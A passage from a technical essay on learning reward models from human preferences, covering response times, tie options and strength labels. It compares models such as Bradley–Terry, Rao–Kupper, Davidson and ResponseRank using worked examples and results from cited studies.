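The next table compares an ordinary Bradley–Terry rater with the lopsided rater from the example above. It shows how many of 1,000 answers arrive within each time limit if each answer takes 30/|v| seconds.

| Time limit | Bradley–Terry rater: A | Bradley–Terry rater: B | Lopsided rater: A | Lopsided rater: B |
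|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | 240 | 55 | 0 | 200 |
| 20 seconds | 342 | 87 | 175 | 225 |
| 30 seconds | 462 | 136 | 350 | 250 |
| 60 seconds | 586 | 206 | 525 | 275 |
| None | 700 | 300 | 700 | 300 |

The Bradley–Terry rater meets the condition at every limit. The lopsided rater fails it because the fastest answers are all Bs. That rater also fails the reverse condition, which would reveal a preference for B. The test therefore correctly doesn't favour A, but it doesn't establish that B is better either.

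The condition is not very demanding. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that data from any symmetric random utility model satisfy it if response times follow their assumption. In the standard models, adding random delays unrelated to v doesn't change this. So a developer who believes in Bradley–Terry loses nothing by applying the test, and gets some protection if that belief is wrong.

### Applying the condition to a population

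Alós-Ferrer and colleagues note that the same reasoning applies when the answers come from many people. A revealed preference for A then means that A has the higher average utility across the population. Response times are therefore useful even when each rater answers only once and choices alone can't separate the three populations.

Suppose every rater's v is their utility gap plus logistic noise, and everyone again takes 30/|v| seconds. Among 1,000 answers, the following numbers arrive within six seconds:

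| Population | A answers within 6 seconds | B answers within 6 seconds | Condition for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (uniform and weak) | 15 | 3 | Holds at every time limit |
| 2 (split and strong) | 351 | 149 | Holds at every time limit |
| 3 (mild majority, intense minority) | 36 | 199 | Fails |

In Population 3, the intense minority answers quickly, so B leads among the fast answers even though A leads overall. The test correctly does not identify A as better on average.

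This works only if people's speed is unrelated to their preferences. If the minority in Population 3 took three times as long as everyone else at any given v, perhaps because they were reading in a second language, A would lead at every time limit, and the developer would wrongly conclude that A has the higher average utility. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues require each person's speed function to be an independent draw, and they compare this requirement to the assumption that units of utility are comparable between people.

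*Who Likes It More?* (Alos Ferrer and Garagnani, 2025) uses response times from large representative surveys to infer group preferences and to rank the strength of preferences in different populations. These times are easier to interpret because survey questions are usually much shorter than a pair of chatbot responses.

### Slow because indifferent, or slow because it is hard

The condition concerns the direction of the average gap. Under symmetric noise, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues can also order gaps by size, even if the amount of noise differs between pairs. If the more popular option is chosen at rate p, their measure is the time below which a fraction (1 − p)/p of that option's response times fall. If A is chosen 70 percent of the time, this is the 43rd percentile of the times for A. They prove that this measure equals the time the rater would need for a momentary difference of 2d, so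 a smaller value means a larger gap.

With the same 30/|v| rule, the percentile is about 18 seconds for the weather report and about 1.8 seconds for the medical answers, which correctly identifies the medical gap as larger. But it is hard to believe that anyone would take only two seconds to judge two long medical answers they can barely tell apart. In the model, noise is a momentary difference in utility, so more noise produces larger differences and faster answers. A person who finds a comparison confusing is more likely to slow down. A developer using this measure would then infer that the difference between the medical answers hardly matters.

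The drift-diffusion model from psychology describes the decision itself. Evidence accumulates at an average rate m with random fluctuations of size s, and the rater decides when the total reaches b in favour of A or −b in favour of B. If the thresholds stay fixed during the decision, standard formulas give

P(A) = σ(2bm/s²) and average decision time = (b/m) × (2P(A) − 1).

At a choice rate of 70 percent, the average time is 0.17 × (s/m)². If a rater chooses A 70 percent of the time on two different pairs but takes ten times as long on one of them, s/m must be about 3.2 times as large for the slow pair. The evidence could be accumulating 3.2 times more slowly (a smaller m) because the rater cares less, or it could be 3.2 times as noisy (a larger s) because the texts are harder to judge. Multiplying m, s and the required evidence b by ten changes neither the choices nor the times. Response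 times therefore don't separate d from β unless something else fixes the noise or the amount of evidence a rater requires.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that their condition also holds for data from this model, so the direction of the preference can still be inferred. They also warn that researchers will have to separate decision time from the time people need to read the options or think through their consequences. When people compare two long responses, reading could easily take up most of the time.

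*Integrating Response Time and Attention Duration in Bayesian Preference Learning* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combines Bradley–Terry choices with a more explicit formula for response time and tests the method on 30 people choosing between mobile phone contracts. In one version, the average time is exp(−c₁|gap| − c₂), where c₂ accounts for the person's general speed. The recorded time includes taking in the contracts as well as deciding. The model treats choice and time as independent given the gap, so it predicts the same times for A answers as for B answers. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues argue that real data contradict this prediction, and their own condition depends on comparing the two sets of times.

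### ResponseRank

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses response times and other signals of preference strength to train reward models. It assumes that a stronger signal means a larger utility gap within a stratum, which is a group of similar comparisons. This is a much weaker assumption than a full model of decision time makes. A stratum might contain one annotator's comparisons of texts of similar length, so that a slow reader's times are never compared with a fast reader's. The method uses only the order of the signals within a stratum, not their values.

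The first step is to write each comparison as a winner and a loser and sort the comparisons in a stratum from strongest to weakest. For response times, the fastest comes first. An artificial item called the anchor, with a fixed score of zero, goes at the end. The reward model then gives each comparison a margin s, the winner's score minus the loser's, and training makes the observed ranking as probable as possible under the Plackett–Luce model. This model builds a ranking from the top by repeatedly choosing one of the remaining items with probability proportional to exp(s). For two comparisons and the anchor, the probability of the ranking is

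[e^(s₁)/(e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + 1)] × [e^(s₂)/(e^(s₂) + 1)].

When the stratum has only one comparison, the formula reduces to e^s/(e^s + 1) = σ(s), which is the Bradley–Terry probability. The anchor makes this possible, because ranking a comparison above zero is the same as predicting that its winner wins. Developers can therefore mix comparisons with and without a strength signal.

For example, two comparisons might have margins of 1.7 and 0.5. The Bradley–Terry loss is 0.642 in total, whichever comparison has the larger margin. The ResponseRank loss is 0.869 if the faster answer has the larger margin and 1.762 if the slower one does. Training with the ResponseRank loss therefore pushes the model to give faster answers larger margins.

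ResponseRank does not separate β from d. If an annotator takes a long time over the medical answers because they are hard to judge, it treats the preference as weak. Sorting comparisons into strata by length or topic helps only if those within each stratum are about equally hard.

### Tests with simulated response times

Kaufmann and colleagues first tested the method on simulated data, where they knew the true utilities. Each run had 50 training pairs, divided among five simulated sources with very different speeds. They used three ways of generating choices and times, and averaged the results over 100 runs:

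| Simulation | Accuracy of Bradley–Terry | Accuracy of ResponseRank | ResponseRank with shuffled times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better item always wins, exact times | 77.7 percent | 82.1 percent | 69.0 percent |
| Bradley–Terry choices, noisy times | 76.9 percent | 80.8 percent | 67.3 percent |
| Drift-diffusion model | 76.3 percent | 77.7 percent | 67.2 percent |

Depending on the simulation, ResponseRank needed 61 to 83 percent of the data to match Bradley–Terry trained on all of it. It also recovered the sizes of the utility gaps better, raising the correlation between true and estimated sizes from 0.53 to 0.67 in the first simulation, 0.53 to 0.68 in the second and 0.50 to 0.56 in the third.

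A bad strength signal can reduce accuracy. With shuffled times, accuracy fell well below that of Bradley–Terry, which ignores times. Ranking all the times together, without separating the five sources, also lowered accuracy below Bradley–Terry in each simulation. All three simulations make larger gaps produce faster answers, so they show what the method can do with an informative signal but not whether annotators' response times provide one.

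### Results on real annotations

Kaufmann and colleagues then trained reward models from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on MultiPref, the dataset with four annotators per pair. They sampled one of the four labels for each pair to imitate ordinary preference data, and ranked the pairs using different signals of preference strength. They tested the models on RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark for reward models, and averaged the scores over 30 runs.

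| Strength signal | Score on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|
| None (Bradley–Terry) | 52.6 |
| Random ranking | 47.7 |
| Response time | 47.2 |
| Stated strength ("slight" or "clear") | 53.2 |
| Agreement between annotators | 55.6 |

Response time did no better than a random ranking. The recorded times covered the whole annotation form, on which people also rated strength, judged several categories and justified their choices. The times mostly tracked text length, with a correlation of 0.47 within a typical annotator's data. Their correlation with consensus among annotators was only −0.08, and it shrank to −0.05 after Kaufmann and colleagues also grouped the pairs by length. These recordings are a poor test of decision time, but many developers' logs probably have the same defect.

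Using stated strength gained 0.6 points over Bradley–Terry, which was not statistically significant. One reason may be that a two-level label can rank a "clear" preference above a "slight" one but can't order two slight ones. A third of the comparisons were alone in their ranking and contributed only an ordinary Bradley–Terry term.

Using agreement gained 3 points and matched the final Bradley–Terry score with about 30 percent fewer pairs, but that reduction leaves out the extra labels needed to measure agreement. Four annotations on each of 70 percent of the pairs is 2.8 times as many labels as one annotation on every pair.

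### Agreement between annotators as a measure of strength

Agreement gave the best results, but it does not measure how strongly people feel. Its simplest version is the absolute difference between the number of votes for A and for B, divided by the number of annotators. With many annotators and a preference rate of 70 percent, it approaches 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40 in Populations 1, 2 and 3 alike. Like the chance that two different raters agree, it depends only on the pooled rate.

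A small panel has the same limitation and adds sampling noise. If four randomly chosen raters each answer once, they are unanimous 25 percent of the time, split three to one 49 percent of the time and tie 26 percent of the time. The preference within the same pair can therefore look strong or weak depending on which four people judge it.

Agreement can also be higher on pairs where annotators' preferences are weaker. It is perfect if everyone prefers the response without a typo, and zero if annotators split evenly between two responses about abortion, even though most of them feel far more strongly about abortion than about typos.

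The score that Kaufmann and colleagues used weights each vote by the strength of the preference. A clear preference counts as 1 and a slight one as 0.5, so if everyone in Population 1 said "slight" and everyone in Population 2 said "clear", the scores would be 0.20 and 0.40. The information about strength comes entirely from these labels, not from the agreement itself. Changing the weight of a slight preference to 0.25 or 0.75 made little difference to the results.

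Agreement can still improve predictions. The pooled rate is the right target for predicting the next annotator's choice, and four votes estimate it better than one. If all rates are equally likely beforehand, four votes out of four for A imply an expected rate of 83 percent, while three out of four imply 67 percent. A reward model trained on one sampled label per pair can't distinguish these cases directly, but the agreement score restores some of the lost information.

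But the additional votes don't explain the whole gain. Kaufmann and colleagues also trained a Bradley–Terry model with the agreement scores converted into target probabilities. This improved the RewardBench 2 score by only 0.5 points, which was not significant, so ranking the comparisons seems to use the scores more effectively. Even so, the reward model is better at predicting judgements, not at measuring average utility. For the Pell Grant chatbot, better prediction would mean greater confidence that most customers would rather not read about the grant.

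## Adding a tie option

Response times are an indirect sign that a comparison was close. A developer can also let raters report this directly by offering "tie" as a third answer next to A and B, and each rater needs to answer only once. Raters with small utility gaps should choose "tie" more often than raters with large ones. Ties should therefore be common in Population 1, where everyone has a gap of 0.847, and rare in Population 2, where everyone has a gap of 5 in one direction or the other.

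Votes on Chatbot Arena fit this expectation. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) reports tie rates for pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes (votes for one model or the other). The median tie rate was 11.4 percent across all these pairs and 21.1 percent across those whose decisive votes split almost evenly. If even splits came mainly from two groups with strong opposing preferences, we would expect fewer ties on the evenly split pairs.

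### The Rao–Kupper and Davidson models

Two extensions of Bradley–Terry assign ties a separate probability. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) explain the reasoning behind both in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*.

Rao and Kupper (1967) start from perception. As in Bradley–Terry, the difference v that a rater senses is their gap d plus logistic noise, but Rao and Kupper assume that raters don't notice differences smaller than a threshold η. The rater answers A if v is above η, B if v is below −η, and "tie" otherwise. With θ = e^η, this gives

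P(A) = e^d/(e^d + θ), P(B) = 1/(1 + θe^d),

P(tie) = (θ² − 1)e^d/[(e^d + θ)(1 + θe^d)].

Davidson (1970) starts from Luce's choice axiom, so the odds of A over B stay at e^d when raters can also call a tie. He adds the requirement that the probability of a tie be proportional to the geometric mean of P(A) and P(B), the square root of their product. The result is

P(A) = e^d/D, P(B) = 1/D, P(tie) = νe^(d/2)/D, where D = e^d + 1 + νe^(d/2).

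The parameters θ in the Rao–Kupper model and ν in Davidson's control how readily raters call a tie. Both models reduce to Bradley–Terry when ties are impossible (θ = 1 or ν = 0). Two equally good responses tie with probability (θ − 1)/(θ + 1) in the Rao–Kupper model and ν/(ν + 2) in Davidson's, so θ = 2 and ν = 1 both give a tie probability of one third.

At these settings, the models still differ for unequal responses. A rater with a gap of 5 calls a tie 1.0 percent of the time under Rao–Kupper and 7.5 percent under Davidson, whose tie probability falls more slowly as the gap grows. Among decisive answers, a rater with a gap of 0.847 chooses A 70 percent of the time under Davidson but 75 percent under Rao–Kupper, because the threshold removes a larger fraction of the B answers than of the A answers. A developer could test which model is more accurate by offering the tie button to a random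 half of the raters.

### Ties in the three populations

Dividing Davidson's formula through by e^(d/2) makes it easier to use:

P(tie) = ν/(ν + e^(d/2) + e^(−d/2)).

With ν = 1, the probability of a tie is 1/(1 + 1.528 + 0.655) = 0.314 for Population 1 and 1/(1 + 12.182 + 0.082) = 0.075 for Population 2.

| Population | A | Tie | B | A's share of decisive answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (uniform and weak) | 48.0 percent | 31.4 percent | 20.6 percent | 70.0 percent |
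| 2 (split and strong) | 64.7 percent | 7.5 percent | 27.7 percent | 70.0 percent |
| 3 (mild majority, intense minority) | 52.6 percent | 20.0 percent | 27.4 percent | 65.8 percent |

Populations 1 and 2 both split 70 to 30 among decisive answers, but ties are four times as common in Population 1. A hundred raters would be enough to see the difference.

But this only works if the developer knows ν. Suppose the answers are those of Population 2, and the developer tries to explain them with a uniform population. Davidson's formulas can be solved for the two unknowns:

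d = ln(P(A)/P(B)) and ν = P(tie)/√(P(A) × P(B)).

They give d = 0.847 and ν = 0.178. A population in which everyone weakly prefers A and is reluctant to press the tie button therefore gives exactly the same answers as Population 2. Conversely, Population 2 with ν = 5.6 gives exactly the same answers as Population 1.

A uniform population can fit any shares of wins, losses and ties on one pair. The three shares add up to 100 percent, so only two of them are independent, and a uniform population has two adjustable quantities. The Rao–Kupper model can also fit any three shares. The tie rate on a single pair therefore cannot by itself separate preference intensity from population share.

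### Learning the tie parameter from other pairs

A developer can estimate ν if the same raters judge many pairs. The simplest way is to include some near copies. Everyone's gap is then close to zero and the tie rate is ν/(ν + 2), which is 33 percent for ν = 1 and 8 percent for ν = 0.178. (Raters may be unusually willing to call a tie when the two texts are visibly the same, so near copies could overstate ν for ordinary pairs.)

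Ordinary pairs help too. For each pair, the developer can calculate an apparent ν by dividing the pooled tie rate by the geometric mean of the pooled shares for A and B. For a single rater who follows Davidson's model this ratio is exactly ν. Pooling raters with different gaps lowers it, because the average of their individual geometric means is smaller than the geometric mean of the averages. The apparent ν therefore equals the true one if all raters have the same gap and falls below it if they disagree. This is what it would be in the three populations if the true ν is 1 and everyone values a third response C halfway between A and B:

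| Population | Apparent ν, A against B | Apparent ν, A against C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (uniform and weak) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 (split and strong) | 0.18 | 0.56 |
| 3 (mild majority, intense minority) | 0.53 | 0.71 |

If a developer finds values near 1 on dozens of pairs but 0.18 on A against B, that is evidence that raters disagree strongly about A and B. If raters disagree about every pair, all the values will be too low, and the highest is only a lower bound on ν.

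This inference assumes that raters share one threshold and apply it to every pair. Neither half of the assumption looks safe.

Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, asked 15 experts on Chinese painting to compare paintings with a tie option. Their tie rates ranged from 0 to 25.7 percent. The experts worked in panels of five, one for each category of painting, so differences between the paintings could explain part of the range. But an expert who never calls a tie in thousands of comparisons is evidently using the option differently from one who calls a tie in about a quarter of them. Experts with higher tie rates also agreed less with the consensus. Zhao and colleagues suspect that excessive ties hide real differences in quality, though the experts might also have been right that the differences were too small to judge.

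If the raters who judged A against B tended to avoid ties, the apparent ν for that pair would be low even without any disagreement about the responses. A developer who records which rater gave each answer can fit a separate ν for each rater. Zhao and colleagues' experts each made 3,060 comparisons, which is plenty for this, although the paper's Davidson fit uses one shared ν. Anonymous raters who each judge a handful of pairs don't provide enough data.

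The other half of the assumption is that the threshold is the same for every pair. Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, tested this on nearly 1.4 million Chatbot Arena votes covering 129 models, of which 20.4 percent were ties. With one tie parameter for all pairs, the Rao–Kupper and Davidson models had errors of more than 10 percent on ties. They then let the parameter vary between pairs, building it from contributions of the two models in each pair, and cut the error by two orders of magnitude. Their main ranking uses 2,580 tie parameters for 3,455 pairs. This version describes the votes well but doesn't support the inference above, because when nearly every pair can have its own ν, a low tie rate on one pair is no longer evidence of disagreement.

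### Dropping ties or splitting them

A reward model's training triples cannot record a tie, so developers often delete tied pairs. Under Davidson's model, this leaves A's share of the decisive answers at 70 percent in Populations 1 and 2 but lowers it to 65.8 percent in Population 3. Intensity affects the rate more when people with mild preferences can abstain. In Population 3, the mild majority ties a quarter of the time and the intense minority almost never does, so the minority is 20 percent of the raters but supplies 25 percent of the decisive answers. If raters called ties much more freely (ν above about 6.4), most of the decisive answers would favour B, as the average utility gap does.

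Ameli and colleagues report that Chatbot Arena's published method instead counted a tie as half a win for each side, which pulls the rate towards 50 percent. With ν = 1, the rate becomes 63.7 percent in Population 1, 68.5 percent in Population 2 and 62.6 percent in Population 3, and the Bradley–Terry margins become 0.563, 0.776 and 0.516. None of these figures is an estimate of the average gap. Readers need to know how ties were counted to interpret a published preference rate.

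The choice matters more for close contests than for rankings. Ameli and colleagues found that the top of the leaderboard was stable across their models, and Zhao and colleagues got almost the same order of paintings from Davidson's model as from Elo ratings that counted ties as half-wins (a rank correlation of 0.995). But when *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* added ties back to the Arena data, the smallest margins shrank further. Dropping ties therefore understates how many votes a study needs to detect a small difference.

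Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, argue that margins also shrink when there is no tie button. They assume that raters follow Rao–Kupper and that someone who would have called a tie flips a coin when forced to choose. The forced-choice data then look like data with half-wins, and the fitted margin is

m = d + ln[(2θ + (1 + θ²)e^(−d))/(1 + θ² + 2θe^(−d))].

The logarithm always has the opposite sign to d, so it shrinks the margin, by at most ln((1 + θ²)/2θ). With θ = 3, that maximum is 0.51, and a true gap of 0.847 yields a margin of 0.647. Liu and colleagues propose correcting for this shrinkage during training.

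The shrinkage in this example depends entirely on the assumption that raters who would call a tie flip a coin when forced to choose. A rater who senses a difference in favour of A that is too small to report as a preference may still pick A when pressed. If forced raters always follow the sign of v, 60 percent of the would-be ties in this example go to A, the overall rate for A is 70 percent, and the margin is 0.847, with no shrinkage. A developer could test the assumption by asking raters who call a tie which response they would choose if they had to.

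### Equally good, equally bad and "cannot tell"

A rater may press a tie button because the two responses are equally good, because they are equally bad, or because the rater cannot judge them. Equally good and equally bad responses both imply a small utility gap, but a developer would want to know when neither response is fit to use. A tie from a rater who cannot judge the responses implies low choice precision and leaves the gap unknown, as with the hard-to-judge medical answers.

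Many interfaces merge these answers. The judging model's instructions in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) call for a tie if the outputs "are of equal quality" or if the judge cannot decide. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) gave its human annotators better options, reserving "Tie" for equally good responses, but its "Both bad / cannot judge" option still combines two of the meanings. Separate buttons for all three would be easy to add.

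*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) distinguishes shared indifference, where several annotators each choose "tie", from disagreement, where they choose opposite responses. A dataset that stores a two-to-two vote as a tie loses this distinction, which the tie option is supposed to provide.

The meaning of a tie also depends on what raters are comparing. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) found that the difficulty and subjectivity of the user's query predicted draws on arena-style sites better than the closeness of the two models' ratings did. Across four rating systems and three datasets, ignoring draws when updating the ratings improved predictions of later votes by a relative 1 to 3 percent, even though the test votes included draws. These results are evidence against treating a draw as a sign that two models are equally able. This is less of a problem for a reward model, which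 scores individual responses. If a strong and a weak model both name the capital of France correctly, a tie between their answers is accurate.

### Training with ties

Most work on training with ties has used simulated ties. Chen and colleagues modified direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO calculates a pair's margin from how much training has changed the model's relative probability of producing the two responses. Chen and colleagues replaced DPO's Bradley–Terry formula with the Rao–Kupper or Davidson formula. Training still increases the margin for a pair with a winner, but it pushes the margin towards zero for a tied pair.

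Chen and colleagues used automatic scores to identify ties. For translation, they generated 32 versions of each sentence and scored them with BLEURT, a metric that compares a translation with a reference. The best and worst versions formed a clear pair, and the two versions with the closest scores formed a tied pair. For summaries, they first trained a model with ordinary DPO, then labelled the pair with the smallest margin for each prompt as a tie. Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO, with the marginally better response as the winner, made the trained models worse at the task. The modified versions of DPO could use the same pairs without this loss, and the ties kept the models closer to their starting point. Instead of estimating the tie parameter, Chen and colleagues assumed that equally matched responses tie half the time, which corresponds to θ = 3, or ν = 2 in the notation used here.

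Guo, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *TODO*, also built Rao–Kupper into DPO. They treated two responses as tied if they had the same quality score in UltraFeedback, a dataset scored by GPT-4, and varied the share of tied pairs in the training data from 0 to 30 percent. Their method predicted preferences better than DPO even on data without ties, so at least some of the gain came from requiring a larger margin for a win, not from the ties themselves. Liu and colleagues also reported better results from a tie-aware model. They used ties labelled by language models and name the lack of human tie labels as their main limitation.

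That limitation is serious because language models can use the tie option very differently from people. A tie parameter estimated from simulated labels describes how the model uses ties, not how people do. In *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026), humans called ties in 14 to 18 percent of 13,952 comparisons of arguments, depending on which quality they were judging, while some combinations of model and prompt produced ties in 63 to 74 percent. In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025), GPT-4.1 called too few ties. It did so in only 4.25 percent of the single-turn Arena conversations it judged, and it often missed ties that people had reported.

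Reward models for generated video have since used human tie labels. In *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* (2025), a plain Bradley–Terry model gave sizeable margins to many pairs that annotators had called ties, while a model trained with ties gave those pairs margins near zero and kept large margins for clear wins. *Reward Lightning* (2026) adopted the same approach. Both papers set the tie parameter to 5 by hand, which in the Rao–Kupper formula means that equally good videos tie two thirds of the time. The training loss is designed to separate ties from wins, so the separation shows that the network can learn the labels. The size of the margins depends partly on the chosen constant, so interpreting them as strength of preference would require estimating the parameter, preferably separately for each annotator.

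Including ties may also make no difference. *RENEW* (2026), which trains models of simulated environments from an artificial judge's preferences, compared leaving out tied pairs with labelling them as half a win for each side. The choice had a small and inconsistent effect across three environments. The judge recorded a tie only when two candidates had exactly the same error, so its ties had none of the ambiguity of human ones.

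A tie is the middle answer on a graded scale, and *Bradley-Terry-Luce models with an ordered response* (1986) includes tie models as special cases of a model for such scales. A tie option, like repeated questions, cannot show which of two very strong preferences is stronger, so we could not measure the intensity of the minority's preference in Population 3 even if we knew the threshold exactly.

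## Adding strength labels

A developer can learn more from strength labels than from a tie button. Each rater still answers only once per pair, but also indicates how much better the chosen response is, with a label such as "slightly" or "much".

Annotators for Meta's Llama 2 chat models chose between two responses and then marked the choice as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better/unsure. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports that Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons this way. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, offered three strengths for each side ("slightly better", "better" and "much better") and an option to reject both responses. They left out a tie option so that annotators would look harder for differences.

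Their guidelines define the strengths mostly by the kind of fault. "Slightly" is for minor differences and matters of personal taste, and annotators can't use it if one response is less correct. "Much better" applies when one response is correct and the other isn't. These rules should make annotators more uniform, but they weaken the link between the label and preference intensity. Annotators have to choose "slightly" when the responses differ only in tone and "much better" when one gets a date wrong, however much or little they care about the difference. If the disagreement in Population 2 were about taste, its raters would have to label their strong preferences "slight".

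### The ordered-response model

Suppose, as in the Rao–Kupper model of ties, that a rater senses a difference v, which is their utility gap d plus logistic noise. The ordered-response model divides the scale of v at fixed cutpoints. With two strengths, the cutpoints are −c, 0 and c. The rater says "A much better" if v is above c, "A slightly better" if it lies between 0 and c, and likewise for B on the negative side. This gives

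P(A much better) = σ(d − c), P(A slightly better) = σ(d) − σ(d − c),

P(B slightly better) = σ(−d) − σ(−d − c), P(B much better) = σ(−d − c).

The two probabilities for A add up to σ(d), so the choice itself still follows Bradley–Terry. With c = 2, the three populations produce these labels:

| Population | A much better | A slightly better | B slightly better | B much better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
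| 1 (uniform and weak) | 24.0 percent | 46.0 percent | 24.5 percent | 5.5 percent |
| 2 (split and strong) | 67.0 percent | 3.0 percent | 1.6 percent | 28.4 percent |
| 3 (mild majority, intense minority) | 38.9 percent | 31.1 percent | 8.5 percent | 21.5 percent |

If the developer knows the cutpoint, a hundred raters are enough to tell these populations apart. "Slightly" makes up 71 percent of the labels in Population 1, 5 percent in Population 2 and 40 percent in Population 3, and the standard error of each share is at most 5 percentage points. Nobody in Population 1 has a gap near 2, but 29 percent of its labels are still "much" because the label depends on the momentary difference v, which includes the noise.

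Averaging the labels loses most of this information. Score them +2, +1, −1 and −2, from "A much better" to "B much better". The average is then

average score = (2p − 1) + [P(A much better) − P(B much better)].

The first part is 0.40 in all three populations. The second is 0.185 in Population 1, 0.386 in Population 2 and 0.174 in Population 3, so the averages are 0.59, 0.79 and 0.57. The averages for Populations 1 and 3 differ by only 0.011, even though their average utility gaps have opposite signs. A developer would need about 50,000 labels before the 0.011 difference reached two standard errors.

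The bracket in this formula also appeared in the proof of the response-time condition. That proof obtained the average gap by adding up P(v > c) − P(v < −c) over every value of c from zero upwards. A strength label measures this difference at only one value of c, and no label measures it beyond the top cutpoint. In Population 3, the part of the sum below c = 2 contributes +0.64 to the average gap and the part above it contributes −1.08. The part that makes the average negative therefore lies entirely within the top category. Changing the minority's gap from −10 to −6 would make the average favour A, but would reduce "B much better" only from 21.5 to 21.2 percent.

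A further label for extreme differences would help. If its cutpoint were 5, then 3.6 percent of the raters in Population 3 would choose this label for A and 19.9 percent for B, so the developer would at least see that the strongest feelings favour B. But this label would have no upper limit either.

### Where raters draw the line

The comparison of the three populations assumed a cutpoint of 2. If everyone in a population instead had a gap of 0.847, and raters said "much" whenever they sensed a difference larger than 0.14, their labels would be 67.0, 3.0, 2.9 and 27.1 percent. These are almost the same as Population 2's 67.0, 3.0, 1.6 and 28.4 percent, and telling the two populations apart would take roughly 1,000 labels even if the model were exactly right. If the cutpoint could differ between the two responses (0.141 for A and 0.078 for B), the percentages would match exactly. A population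 with uniformly mild preferences and a low threshold for saying "much" can therefore produce the same labels as one divided between two groups with strong, opposing preferences.

So the developer has to learn the cutpoints from other pairs, as with the tie parameter. On near copies, the model predicts "much" with probability 2σ(−c), which is 24 percent if the cutpoint c is 2 and 93 percent if it is 0.14. But raters' judgments are probably less noisy when two texts are nearly identical, so a cutpoint estimated from near copies would be too high for ordinary pairs.

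Cutpoints can also differ between people, which can be addressed by comparing each label with the same rater's other labels. If someone chooses "much" for nine pairs in ten, that label is weak evidence of a strong preference. ResponseRank handles this by ranking labels only within groups, such as one annotator's comparisons. Kaufmann and colleagues also caution that explicit strength labels require extra effort from annotators and that people may be poor judges of how strong their own preferences are.

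*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) presents a larger dataset with the same strength options, containing 40,476 pairs from more than 6,400 annotators. Its labels suggest that different groups of annotators use the options differently. In the subsets for general prompts, science and code, the overall labels peak near "better" on each side. In the multilingual subset, as in the older HelpSteer2 data, they peak in the middle. Wang and colleagues suspect that the vendor for the first three subsets trained its annotators to give stronger judgements, while a different vendor supplied the multilingual annotators. They also suggest that the multilingual prompts, which came from an older collection of ChatGPT conversations, were easier.

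Neither explanation fits all the data. Scale AI, the vendor with the strong judgements, also annotated the HelpSteer2 pairs, whose labels peak in the middle. The code prompts came from the same older collection as the multilingual prompts, yet their labels are strong. Whatever the cause, a developer who applied one cutpoint to the whole dataset could mistake a difference in prompts or training for a difference in how strongly people feel. With three to five labels per pair, the average annotator contributed roughly 20 to 30 labels to the dataset, which is enough to estimate that person's habits crudely if the file identifies annotators.

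### Whether "much" means more than "slightly"

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) offers a small test of whether the labels carry information. Participants compared pairs of answers to queries from their own ChatGPT histories, where one answer in each pair drew on personal details about them. They rated each pair on a five-point scale that ran from one answer being much better, through "about the same", to the other being much better. Ten participants returned after three days and judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

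| First answer | Same response preferred again | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9 percent |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6 percent |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0 percent |

The 15-point difference is in the expected direction, but its standard error is about 11 points even if we treat all 75 comparisons as independent, and they came from only ten people. The rate for "slightly" is also better than it looks, because someone answering at random would have repeated their choice only about 41 percent of the time. This is because a repeat answer of "about the same" counted as a failure, and 18 percent of the judgements in the main study were ties.

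Even a precise version of this result would leave the three populations in play. With a cutpoint of 2 and no memory of the first answer, the ordered-response model predicts the following rates of repeating a choice:

| Population | After "much" | After "slightly" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (uniform and weak) | 62.6 percent | 56.1 percent |
| 2 (split and strong) | 99.2 percent | 87.1 percent |
| 3 (mild majority, intense minority) | 89.8 percent | 71.4 percent |

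In Population 1 everyone has the same gap, so raters who said "much" don't feel more strongly than those who said "slightly". They still repeat their choices more often, because more of the "much" labels favour A, which every rater tends to choose again. The retest compared only the direction of the two answers. Measuring how often a "much" was followed by another "much" would test more directly whether people have stable intensities to report.

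Larger but less direct evidence comes from the reward models for Llama 2. Touvron and colleagues trained a model on annotators' choices, without the strength labels, and tested how often it agreed with annotators on new pairs. Its accuracy fell steadily from 79.1 percent for pairs marked "significantly better" to 54.5 percent for "negligibly better" or unsure. The labels must therefore reflect something in the responses that other annotators' choices also reflect. As Meta's chat models improved, "negligibly better" and unsure labels became more common and "significantly better" less common, as one would expect if annotators were reacting to the responses.

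This gradient is also weak evidence about disagreement. In Population 3, a reward model that always predicts A is right on 64 percent of the "much" labels and 79 percent of the "slightly" ones, because most of the dissenters feel strongly. If such pairs had dominated the Llama 2 data, accuracy would have fallen as the stated strength rose. The data could still include a minority of them without reversing the pattern.

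### Putting strength into the training loss

Write Δ for the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's. Ordinary Bradley–Terry training minimises −ln σ(Δ). Touvron and colleagues subtract a margin term m that depends on the label:

margin loss = −ln σ(Δ − m).

In the larger of the two versions, m is 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for the weakest label. The developer chooses this constant, which is separate from the Bradley–Terry margin between two responses. With m = 3, a score difference of 3 gives a loss of 0.693, the same as a difference of zero would give without the term, so training keeps pushing the two scores apart.

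Wang and colleagues moved the strength outside the logarithm in their HelpSteer2 experiments:

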